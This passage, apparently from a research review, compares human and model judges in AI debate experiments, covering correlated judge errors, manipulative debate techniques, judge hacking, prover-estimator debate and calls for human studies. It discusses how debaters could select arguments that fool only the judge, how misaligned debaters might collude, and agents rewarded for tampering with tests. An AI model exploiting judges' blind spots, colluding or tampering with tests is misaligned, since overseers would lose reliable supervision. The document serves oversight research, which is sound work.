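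Discussion also lowered the accuracy of some panels in Carro and colleagues' study. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent (p = 0.022). Judges tended to give way to the majority. On panels of three that needed no consensus, 25 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority.

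The abstract suggests that incorrect positions might be more persuasive than correct ones, because outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer more often than outvoted judges who were wrong adopted it. This difference was not significant after correction, and it was reversed on panels that mixed five different models. The judges were also exchanging views with no reward for winning, so the result has little bearing on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

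Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = 0.006). About half of that gain recovered accuracy the panels had lost during the debate, which they had started at 61.3 percent. Unlike the other panels, the mixed panels also had demographic personas, so it isn't clear that the variety of models caused the improvement.

### How far the title holds

Carro and colleagues suggest that their model judges did not benefit, while those in the hidden-text experiment did, because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when it has to revise an existing belief. Khan and colleagues' model judges had not seen the story, so they started at 48 percent accuracy and had much to learn. The models in the new study had probably encountered the facts in training, and when they were wrong, it was often because the experimenters had told them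 to be.

This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the contrast in the title. The people in the study were unfamiliar with the topics and learned from the debaters, so they were in much the same position as a model that hasn't read the story. The contrast may then be between judges who lack the facts and judges who have them, with people in the first group and models in the second because of the choice of questions.

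Results for one of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, support this reading. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their own experiments, reports improvements over consultancy in code, logic and mathematics for weaker judges above a certain level of ability. Gemini 3 Flash was one of these judges. It could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles alone, but it judged solutions much better with a critic. On Carro and colleagues' questions, the same model was right 93 percent of the time before reading any of the debate. The comparisons differ, since one measures debate against open consultancy and the other against the judge's first answer. Even so, a weaker model can clearly learn from a debate that contains something it couldn't work out alone. Elasky and colleagues tied the benefit to a critic that judges solutions better than the judge does, and nobody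 measured whether Claude Opus 4.5 had that kind of advantage on Carro and colleagues' questions.

It is also doubtful that all the judges were weaker than the debaters. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.2 scored 50 on a general index of model ability at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49. Carro and colleagues don't state which setting they used, so their GPT-5.2 may have been less capable than the one scored. Still, the only model that improved significantly without an assigned belief may have been no weaker than the debaters. The team acknowledges that the gap in ability was narrow for the larger models and says this may explain some of the mixed results.

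They also suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models were too far below them. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, because it was probably even closer to the debaters than Claude Sonnet 4 was, yet it gained the most. People don't fit easily either, because debate helped them even though the team presumes that the gap between them and the debaters was the widest. Weaker judges also don't always benefit less from debate. Kenton and colleagues found that, in training, extra rounds helped a weakened judge more than the standard one.

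Finally, the scores depend on an answer key that nobody independent has checked. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves, without asking experts in each field to verify either. Some statements are debatable. For example, one counted as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which depends on what counts as an organ. Such loose wording matters most for the best-informed judges. When a model that starts at 93 percent makes a mistake, the question may be flawed, so a debate that leaves the model's answer unchanged has not necessarily failed.

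A fairer comparison would use questions that people and models get wrong about equally often before the debate, without anyone telling the models what to believe. It would also give both the same instructions about prior knowledge. Events after a model's training would be one source of such questions, if the debaters could look them up.

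## Where human and model judges agree and where they differ

Three of the studies described so far used both people and models as judges. The table below gives gains in percentage points, and its last column is accuracy after debate minus accuracy after consultancy.

| Study and judges | Task | What the judge lacked | Unaided baseline | Gain from debate | Advantage over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
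| Khan and colleagues, people | Questions about stories | The story | 60% | +28 | +10 |
| Same study, GPT-4-Turbo | Same | The story | 48% | +28 | +22 |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | COVID-19 claims | Expertise and the cited sources | 63% | +7 | +10 |
| Same study, models | Same | The cited sources | Not reported for GPT-4o | Unknown | Positive, up to +19 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Little-known technologies | Familiarity with the topic | 41% | +16 | +9 |
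| Same study, five larger models | Same | Very little | 85–93% | −6 to +6 | +2 (Claude Sonnet 4 only) |

The last row covers models with no assigned belief. Only one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, also judged consultancies.

Human judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all three studies. The margins of error are wide, so the similarity across studies may be a coincidence, but model judges' gain from debate varied much more, from 2 to 22 points.

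The contrast between people and models changes when gains are measured as the percentage reduction in each judge's errors. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate reduced people's errors by 28 percent, GPT-5.2's by 37 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's by 43 percent, though the last figure is a fall from only 14 errors to 8. Debate increased Claude Sonnet 4's errors by 43 percent. By this measure, people fall in the middle of the range of models.

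### What a stand-in must get right

A model judge could represent people well enough for one purpose and not for another. In rising order of difficulty, a stand-in would have to:

1. rank the procedures in the same order as people do, which is enough for choosing between debate and consultancy;
2. become more or less accurate when people do as debaters grow more persuasive, which is needed to predict what better debaters will do to human judgement;
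3. make the same errors on the same arguments, which is needed if debaters train against the model and people then rely on the result.

The evidence mostly supports the first requirement when comparing debate with consultancy. Human and model judges both did better with debate in all three studies. This is an easy test, because a model judge whose results were unrelated to people's would still rank two procedures in the same order as people half the time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, both for people and for Claude Sonnet 4.

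The evidence is less consistent on whether debate is better than no help at all. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both human and model judges. Carro and colleagues found that it helped people and GPT-5.2, but that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after a debate. An experimenter using a model in place of people could therefore have concluded either that debate helps people or that it doesn't, depending on the model.

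Researchers have hardly tested how more persuasive debaters affect human judges. Khan and colleagues showed that model judges become more accurate as the debaters' ratings rise and less accurate as advisers improve, but people judged only three of the debaters. The small experiment with the two weaker debaters also tested them as advisers in consultancies. They were less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo was, in that people's accuracy depended less on whether the adviser was defending the right answer. That fits the trend for model judges. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues each used a single model as debater, so their results can't show a trend.

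There is some reason to expect trends to differ between human and model judges. Chen and colleagues compared what persuades people and models in Reddit discussions. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both, but assertive wording helped only with people. Appeals to credibility, combined with other kinds of appeal, worked better on models than on people. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42 percent of people and 24 percent of models, though there were only about 60 such replies.

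The same model can also be too easy or too hard to persuade, depending on its instructions. Chen and colleagues had the models either play the person who had posted the opinion or predict that person's reaction as an outside observer. All eight were harder to persuade as observers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the person, it wrongly accepted a reply in 38 percent of its judgements and wrongly rejected one in 8 percent. As an observer, it wrongly accepted a reply in 9 percent and wrongly rejected one in 38 percent.

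### The same errors on the same arguments

Of the three studies, only the one by Rahman and colleagues offers evidence on shared errors, because it reports how often people and models gave the same verdict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects such a rate for the judges' accuracy:

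k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For true-or-false verdicts, c_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and c_exp is the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent. A score of 0 means the judges agree no more often than independent errors would produce, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

For people and GPT-4o without a persona, the published figures give c_obs = 0.679 and c_exp ≈ 0.580 after a debate, so k is about 0.24. For people and the persona judges, k is about 0.12. Each k has a margin of error of at least 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance. Both values are much closer to 0 (independence) than to 1 (complete overlap). Two people judging the same debate might not have a much higher k, but Rahman and colleagues don't report that figure, so it's hard to say how far the models fall short of it.

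Existing data may contain better evidence of whether people and models make the same mistakes. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts people had read, but they did not report how often both were wrong about the same one. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people and models also judged debates from the same collection, but the larger models made few mistakes there. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would make about nine errors to compare across the 92 debates in the main human test.

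### Other differences between the studies

Besides the kind of judge, the most obvious difference between the studies is the judges' prior knowledge. GPT-4-Turbo, like the human judges, had to learn about the stories from the debaters, while the models in the other two studies had probably been trained on much of the material.

How a debate can help also depends on what the judge lacks. When a text is hidden, human and model judges lack the same information, and a verified quotation can supply it. Khan and colleagues pointed out that knowledge a debater absorbed in training is harder to cite or check. When the debaters are more capable than the judge, the judge may have to decide whether to believe a claim that nobody in the debate can prove. The size of the gap also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a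 given difference in skill, but all four did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

The human judges also differed between studies. Khan and colleagues trained and selected their judges, while Carro and colleagues used online participants for a single session each. Careful selection might help most in consultancy, because the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges varied more there than in debate, mainly when the adviser was dishonest. With less selected judges, accuracy should then fall more in consultancy than in debate, which would make debate's advantage look larger. The three studies do not show this pattern, but the differences between their tasks could hide it.

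Finally, the model judges are about two generations apart. GPT-4-Turbo scored 12 points lower than people in the test that began in December 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 33 points higher in the study published in October 2026. Progress in AI explains only part of that reversal. GPT-4o judged in two of the studies, and after a debate it was level with people on COVID-19 claims (69.8 against 70.1 percent) but 27 points ahead on little-known technologies. The judge was nominally the same model in both, but the questions and the people were different. Newer debaters may also argue better, so the human results from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable either.

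### Why agreement on ordinary debates is not enough

An invented example shows why shared errors are the hardest requirement. Suppose a person and a model judge react identically to a dishonest debater's arguments, except for the 2 percent that fool only the model. If an experimenter shows both judges one argument from each of 150 debates, they will disagree in about three cases. Because they agree in the other 98 percent, the model looks like an excellent stand-in.

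Now let the debater write 16 independent arguments for each debate and submit the one that the model judge finds most convincing. The chance that none of the 16 fools only the model is 0.98^16, or about 0.72. The debater therefore finds at least one such argument with probability

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28.

If the debater always submits that argument, the two judges disagree in 28 percent of debates, although neither judge has changed. If the debater had 100 arguments to choose from, the judges would disagree in 87 percent.

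Real samples aren't independent. If a model's weakness appears only on certain questions, the debater will find many usable arguments for those and none for the rest, and the overall figure will be lower than 28 percent. An opponent may also expose an argument that exploits the weakness. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters chose among 16 arguments and GPT-4-Turbo became more accurate, so weaknesses of this kind did not outweigh the benefits of better arguments. However, GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the 16 candidates varied much more when the debater was defending the wrong answer, so selection had more room to raise the ratings of dishonest arguments.

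Conversely, if 2 percent of arguments fool only people, choosing arguments by the model's verdicts will barely exploit that weakness, so the results will overestimate how well people judge.

### How closely model evaluators match people

Models can agree closely with people when evaluating single answers, a task researchers have studied much more than debate judging. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built from riddles in many cultures, two model judges agreed with human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was between 0.79 and 0.81.

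However, the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Together they accepted 9.0 percent of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9 percent of those from GPT-5.5. These were two of the strongest models tested, and leniency towards them is a problem for a judge meant to supervise systems more capable than itself. Each judge also rejected more than a quarter of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5 percent of answers labelled simply correct.

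How closely a model agrees with people also depends on how closely people agree with one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares the best of eight model judges with a human ceiling, which is the agreement between one person and the rest. On the PandaLM benchmark, the model's kappa was 0.753 and the ceiling was 0.920. On the Judge's Verdict benchmark, the model scored 0.620 and the ceiling was 0.562. A model can exceed the ceiling where people often disagree, so comparing a model with human agreement is not very informative unless that agreement is high.

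*Debatable Intelligence* (2025), in which people and models rated debate speeches, is the closest of these tests to debate. Some models agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B agreed with them even more closely. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. Such a judge could rank speeches as people do and still misjudge how highly people would rate them, much as GPT-4-Turbo ranked debate above consultancy but exaggerated the difference. Rating a speech is also easier than finding the true answer when one speaker is trying to mislead.

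### Errors that models share

Model judges often agree with one another more than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On seven datasets that people had rated on ordered scales, average agreement among the four models ranged from 0.38 to 0.70, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Their average agreement with the human ratings was lower on every dataset, ranging from 0.18 to 0.53. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written instructions left out, which could explain part of the models' disagreement with them.

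Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

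n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For these three models, the result is about 1.4. For comparison, the correlation between the errors of people and plain GPT-4o in the COVID-19 debates works out at about 0.24. The tasks differ, but it seems that a strong model's mistakes are a better guide to another strong model's mistakes than to a person's.

The correlation between the errors of strong models and those of small open ones was only 0.07, so mixing the two made a panel's errors more independent. This did not always improve the panel's verdicts. On the same set of comparisons, a majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of eleven.

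Shared errors matter most when they link a judge to the model it is judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. As a result, the judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge cannot mark a right answer as correct if it gets the question wrong itself.

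Goel and colleagues found that nine judges scoring 39 models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was ten points more accurate. The researchers also found that when a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels, it improved more if the two had different strengths.

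None of these evaluators heard an opponent, whose role is to expose errors the judge would otherwise miss. But an opponent can't expose an error it shares. In the studies by Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues, the main model judge was the same model as both debaters, so all three could have missed the same errors. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign that judges favored debaters built on their own model, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Such mistakes had little chance to affect the results in those experiments, because one debater always had to defend the right answer. When debaters choose their own answers, both can settle on the same wrong one, and a judge that shares their mistake will accept it.

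## Do model judges answer the question about people?

How much these shared errors matter depends on what the model judge is for. Some researchers use model judges to get an early, cheap estimate of how people would judge. Others expect models to do the judging in real training, where resembling people matters much less. Several researchers at UK AISI reply that people will still have to make decisions that no model can make for them, so human judgement needs study either way. These views can be combined. Irving, for example, argues for studying human judgement and has also proposed debate rules that would tolerate some human mistakes.

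### A cheap first test

Kenton and colleagues cited cost and speed as reasons for using model judges in their 2024 study, and Radhakrishnan postponed using human judges until a later stage. This reasoning is most convincing when experimenters want to find faults in a procedure. For example, if a critic can win simply by writing more, they can discover that with a model judge and fix the rules before recruiting people.

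In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a team at Brown University had six language models judge debates before showing them to people. The team generated debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The team kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away from it. Otherwise, it generated a new version.

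Then 369 people judged one debate each. The manipulation moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (p = 0.002), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. So the techniques, which had passed a test on models, also worked on people, at least when pooled.

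The weakness of such a screen is that it discards anything that persuades people but not models. Chen and colleagues found that assertive wording on Reddit persuaded people but not models, and a debate that relied on it might never have reached the Brown team's participants. Researchers also often skip the later check with people. Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both trained debaters against model judges, and neither team reports showing the resulting debates to people.

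Defenders can answer that a screen only has to direct human effort better than chance, and that a team can cover the blind spot by also showing people a random sample of the rejected debates. That seems right, and it would not cost much. The Brown team paid each participant $4.50 plus a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, so 400 completed sessions cost at most $2,000 before the recruiting site's fees. Cost is a serious obstacle to using human verdicts throughout training, but it is a weak reason to leave people out of a final test.

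### Models as the actual supervisors

In 2026 Kenton and colleagues gave a different reason for using a model judge. They expect developers to use current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation. Much of what developers want is too vague to check automatically. For example, passing a set of tests doesn't establish that other programmers can maintain a coding agent's code. People can't judge such work fast enough, so a model has to. On this view, the 2019 question about people becomes much less urgent, and the judge's accuracy is what matters.

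Kenton and colleagues have another reason to care about accuracy. They worry that an agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could learn a general habit of acting as though the end justifies the means. They see preventing such supervision mistakes as debate's main contribution to alignment.

But a model judge may not be accurate enough. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model against its own verdicts, with no reference answer, assumes that those verdicts track correctness, and that this assumption fails for structural reasons. Kenton and colleagues themselves suspect that a model under strong training pressure will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. They could see this happening because they had the answers to their mathematics problems. For fuzzy tasks, they suggest training small models and replacing the answer key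 with a more powerful model that isn't used in the training. Researchers can do that, but a company training its most capable model has no stronger one to use.

Kenton and colleagues reply that the opposing debater provides the protection a lone judge lacks, while people set the rules and audit the results. They also want to replace their word limits with rules that don't restrict what a critic can express. This division of labor is reasonable, but it still requires human judgement, in a different role. Elasky and colleagues recommend auditing their two conditions, that the critic has an advantage over the judge and that the judge checks criticism, before anyone uses debate to produce rewards on a new kind of task. Measuring the critic's advantage requires trusted answers, and for fuzzy tasks those will often have to come from people.

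An auditor would also have to rule out collusion. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that systems which are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They plan to start with systems that aren't that badly misaligned, but someone would have to establish by some means other than debate that the starting model meets this condition.

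### What people still have to decide

Irving made a similar point in an October 2025 keynote. According to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of the talk, machine learning researchers are eager to automate away human feedback, but they still spot-check the data and outputs afterwards, so their biases enter at that stage instead.

In May 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, made the fullest version of this case. Irving was one of the authors. They argue that training depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing data to auditing systems and overseeing them at work, and that researchers have barely studied the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. They name five bottlenecks:

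- People's judgements are biased and shift with the context.
- People hold different values and disagree about them.
- People can attend to only so much and work only so fast.
- People have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise.
- People can't fully check work that goes beyond their own expertise.

Model judges clearly help with attention and speed, and they can help with verification when they know more than the available people. They help least with contested values, because somebody has to decide whose values the judge should apply. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by many of the same researchers, notes that values differ between people and cultures, depend on context and change over time. There is no answer key for values, but the main debate experiments all used questions with known answers so that the experimenters could score the judges.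 They therefore provide almost no evidence about disputes over values, whether the judges were people or models.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe, by estimating the probability that the new system isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Some of the work is well defined, such as writing code for an experiment. But someone also has to decide how much an experiment on a model deliberately made to misbehave reveals about a real one. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise, because they lack clear criteria and human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

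Scientists have corrected many errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't rely on the same process, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice, and agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

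Even correct findings can mislead when people combine them. Suppose a reviewer starts out undecided about whether a system is scheming, and ten favorable papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and therefore show nothing, the probability is about

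0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percent. A panel of model judges that share training data could easily miss such an assumption, and so could a panel of people who share a theory.

Debate might help by breaking a hard question into easier ones. However, Bowkis and colleagues note that some of the smaller questions will still call for judgement, while existing protocols assume that one person can answer each clearly and correctly. The protocols also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

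The same points can also be used to argue against relying on human judgement. If people are systematically wrong about these questions, keeping them involved doesn't provide much safety. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues give another reason for doubt in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They reanalyzed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

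Bowkis and colleagues answer that breaking up a question is still useful if people judge the parts better than the whole. Whether they do is unknown, but researchers could test it with tasks that an expert can check and a layperson can't. They would take the expert's verdict as the correct answer and measure how much each procedure helps the layperson. Irving and Askell wanted similar experiments in 2019. So the evidence that people are weak judges is a reason to run more experiments with them, though it doesn't suggest the results will be good.

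### Rules that tolerate human error

Irving, who has since helped launch an alignment research organization called Resolution, proposed in May 2025 that the rules of debate should allow for mistakes nobody can locate in advance. In the mathematical versions of debate, the procedure consults a person on the small questions at the end of each line of argument. UK AISI's post replaces the assumption that these answers are correct, or wrong only at random, with a weaker one:

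Pr(the person is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from μ.

Here μ is a distribution of questions and ε is a small limit on the error rate. The errors can be systematic, and nobody has to know where they are.

The protocol uses this assumption in a debate where Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose any set of questions that covers no more than a share ε of μ and replace the person's answers to them with any answers he likes. If Alice's case depends on one doubtful human judgement, Bob can overwrite it and win. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds under every set of errors of the permitted size.

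Bob could cheat by changing the set as the debate goes on. Irving prevents this with a technique from cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Cliff decides whether to reject each question and returns to his saved state after every decision, so his choices can't adapt to the debate. The protocol also tests Cliff on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many.

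μ is hard to choose. Suppose it covers a million ordinary questions and ε is 1 percent. Bob can then overwrite 10,000 answers, while a debate might consult people only 300 times. If Bob can foresee those 300 questions, he can overwrite all their answers and defeat even an honest Alice. One commenter described a version of this problem in a debate over whether a particular computer program ever stops. The relevant questions are such a tiny fraction of all questions about programs that Bob could reject every one.

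We could instead count errors only among the questions that trained debaters put to people. If the limit applied to the 300 questions in this debate, Bob could overwrite only three. But the protocol would then assume that people are at least 99 percent accurate on questions chosen by debaters who are trying to win, which is much harder to believe.

The same commenter asked how to measure ε when, for many important questions, there are no correct answers to compare with. The respondent said that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers, which would give a partial estimate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. This bases the limit on competitiveness rather than safety, and the respondent conceded that it "isn't amazing". In a comment on the institute's research agenda, Irving said that a protocol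 could at least report uncertainty whenever a small set of human errors would reverse the answer.

The proposal lowers how reliable people have to be, but someone still has to measure their reliability. It also gives experimenters a more specific target than average accuracy: how often people err on the questions that debates produce. Experiments with a model judge can't measure that error rate unless the model makes the same errors as people.

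Juries are another way to cope with errors nobody can locate. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) wrote about them in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which calls for solutions to the problem. As Carro and colleagues summarize it, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the danger. The benefit depends on the jurors having different weaknesses. Suppose each of three jurors can be fooled on 5 percent of questions. If these are the same questions for all three, a dishonest debater can fool the majority on 5 percent. If the weaknesses are independent, the share is

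3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percent. A debater who looks for those questions can still find some, but has far fewer to choose from.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata left open how a jury should use its members' confidence, how diverse it should be, whether its members should talk to each other, and whether it should include both people and models. Carro and colleagues' results are relevant to all four questions, but the researchers acknowledge a basic limitation. Their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe average cases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to know how a jury copes with the worst claim a debater could steer it towards.

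Protocol designers would also need to know what kind of mistakes people make. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests analyzing debate judges with signal detection theory. This method separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general tendency to accept whatever a debater says. If a judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, ability is

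d′ = z(a) − z(f),

where z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. The tendency to reject is c = −½[z(a) + z(f)], and a negative value means the judge accepts too readily.

The consultancies run by Michael and colleagues show why this is useful. With GPT-4 as adviser, people accepted 74 percent of right answers and 13 percent of wrong ones, which gives d′ ≈ 1.8 and c ≈ 0.24. With human advisers, they accepted 40 percent of wrong answers and, if half the advisers were honest, about 88 percent of right ones, which gives d′ ≈ 1.4 and c ≈ −0.46. Overall accuracy was fairly similar, but people were too suspicious of GPT-4 and too trusting of human advisers, so a rule that corrected one error would make the other worse.

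How much of this protection developers need depends on which of two worlds they are in, a question Irving's keynote left open. In the world he called Adversaria, capable systems exploit every gap in their supervision, so a rare human error can be fatal. In Basinland, roughly correct training tends to lead a system to the intended behavior, and some mistakes do no lasting harm. Most debate experiments measure average accuracy, which would be much more informative in Basinland than in Adversaria.

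### The seven questions, seven years later

Irving and Askell's seven questions were about people. The table shows what kind of evidence exists on each for AI debate.

| Question from 2019 | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without selection or training | Yes | Yes |
| Finding good judges without an answer key | One study | No direct test in debates |
| Transfer of skill between domains | None | No direct test |
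| Effect of practice and training | No controlled comparison | Yes |
| Types of question that suit judges | Only by comparing separate studies | Yes |
| Restrictions on what debaters may say | Partial | Yes |
| Teams of judges | Yes | Yes |

Experiments with human judges have addressed four of the questions, at least in part. The only controlled evidence on training and on types of question comes from models. Nobody has properly tested transfer with either kind of judge. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues could provide a start, because the same four models judged several very different tasks.

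The best evidence on untrained people is recent and not very encouraging. Carro and colleagues' participants, most of whom judged a single debate, were right somewhat more often than not. In the Brown experiment, people were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second (p < 0.001). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* attributes this difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, one of which may have been harder.

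The experiment also suggests a possible way to find good judges. Only 30 percent of participants correctly named the side that had used a manipulative technique, and these participants voted for that side less often than the others did (48 percent against 63 percent). Experimenters know where they planted the manipulation, so they could score judges on spotting it without knowing the answer to the debated question. But the test would need redesigning first, because participants named the manipulative side after giving their verdict, and people who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

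Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues compared their trained judges with an untrained group. In the Brown experiment, people who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others who explained their verdicts. The team suggests using checklists from research on courtroom judges to direct attention to the evidence. Checklists might help, but people who notice physical evidence may just be better at solving mysteries.

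Most of the human evidence on restrictions comes from OpenAI's changes to its debate rules, which had no statistical comparison. The Brown experiment indirectly supports restrictions, because allowing jargon, fallacies and extra length gave one side an advantage unrelated to the truth. It did not test whether a judge or moderator could enforce a ban on them.

The results from human judges are all limited because the AI debaters were already trained models that followed instructions and, at most, chose among several drafts with another model's help. Nobody has trained AI debaters on human verdicts and then checked whether the honest side still wins.

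### New calls for human experiments

UK AISI has asked outside researchers to take up much of this work through the Alignment Project, its program for bringing other disciplines into alignment research. It took its questions about confidence, pooling and discussion from the 2019 article and added several others. It asks whether giving people more time improves training enough to make up for fewer verdicts, which questions people should put to a strong model, whether tone or apparent confidence indicates an AI expert's reliability, and whether people ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it slavishly. At least one large developer has brought in the kind of expertise Irving and Askell asked for. Bridgers, a cognitive scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a talk on AI assistance for human raters, *Scalable Oversight* (2024).

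The agenda also proposes running new debate protocols with human participants. One is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed to deal with obfuscated arguments (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, an estimator gives a probability for each, and the prover then challenges an estimate it thinks is wrong. The estimator doesn't have to find the hidden flaw in a long argument, a task that defeated the honest debaters at OpenAI. The protocol's guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. UK AISI wants experimenters to check whether real debates are stable by making small changes and seeing how much the outcome moves.

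It also wants someone to repeat the OpenAI work on cross-examination, which later human experiments left out.

Not all of these proposals require human judges, since people could play the debaters instead, as in 2019. In its earlier research agenda, from May 2025, UK AISI called for tests of debate with "human participants and/or current AI systems". An experiment without human judges could fit that wording. But UK AISI also listed the design of human adjudication as a separate problem in that agenda, and mentioned that there may be reliable ways to "jailbreak" people, as users do with chatbots.

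If models take over most of the judging, the most relevant human experiments may be about auditing. UK AISI's plans include trials in which people look for suspicious behavior in AI systems' work. An auditor may review many harmless cases and have to stay alert for a rare bad one, often in unfamiliar code. The debate experiments don't show how well people do this, because a debate judge knows that one of two opposing answers is wrong and has a debater pointing to the alleged mistake.

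Two studies published in October 2026 cover some of the requested research. Carro and colleagues cite the agenda as a reason for testing groups of judges, and the Brown team says its study builds on calls to test human judgement under adversarial argument. Neither team trained its debaters or used prover-estimator debate or cross-examination.

Training debaters on human verdicts would be expensive but feasible. Arnesen and colleagues used about 20,000 model verdicts in two rounds of training. At the Brown team's base rate of $4.50 per session, the same number of human verdicts would cost about $90,000 before fees, well within the £200,000 that UK AISI has offered academics and nonprofits. Because the training ran in two rounds, researchers could collect the human verdicts in two large batches instead of pausing training after every step. Paid volunteers judging one debate each would probably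 make many mistakes, but an experiment on judge hacking needs to include those mistakes.
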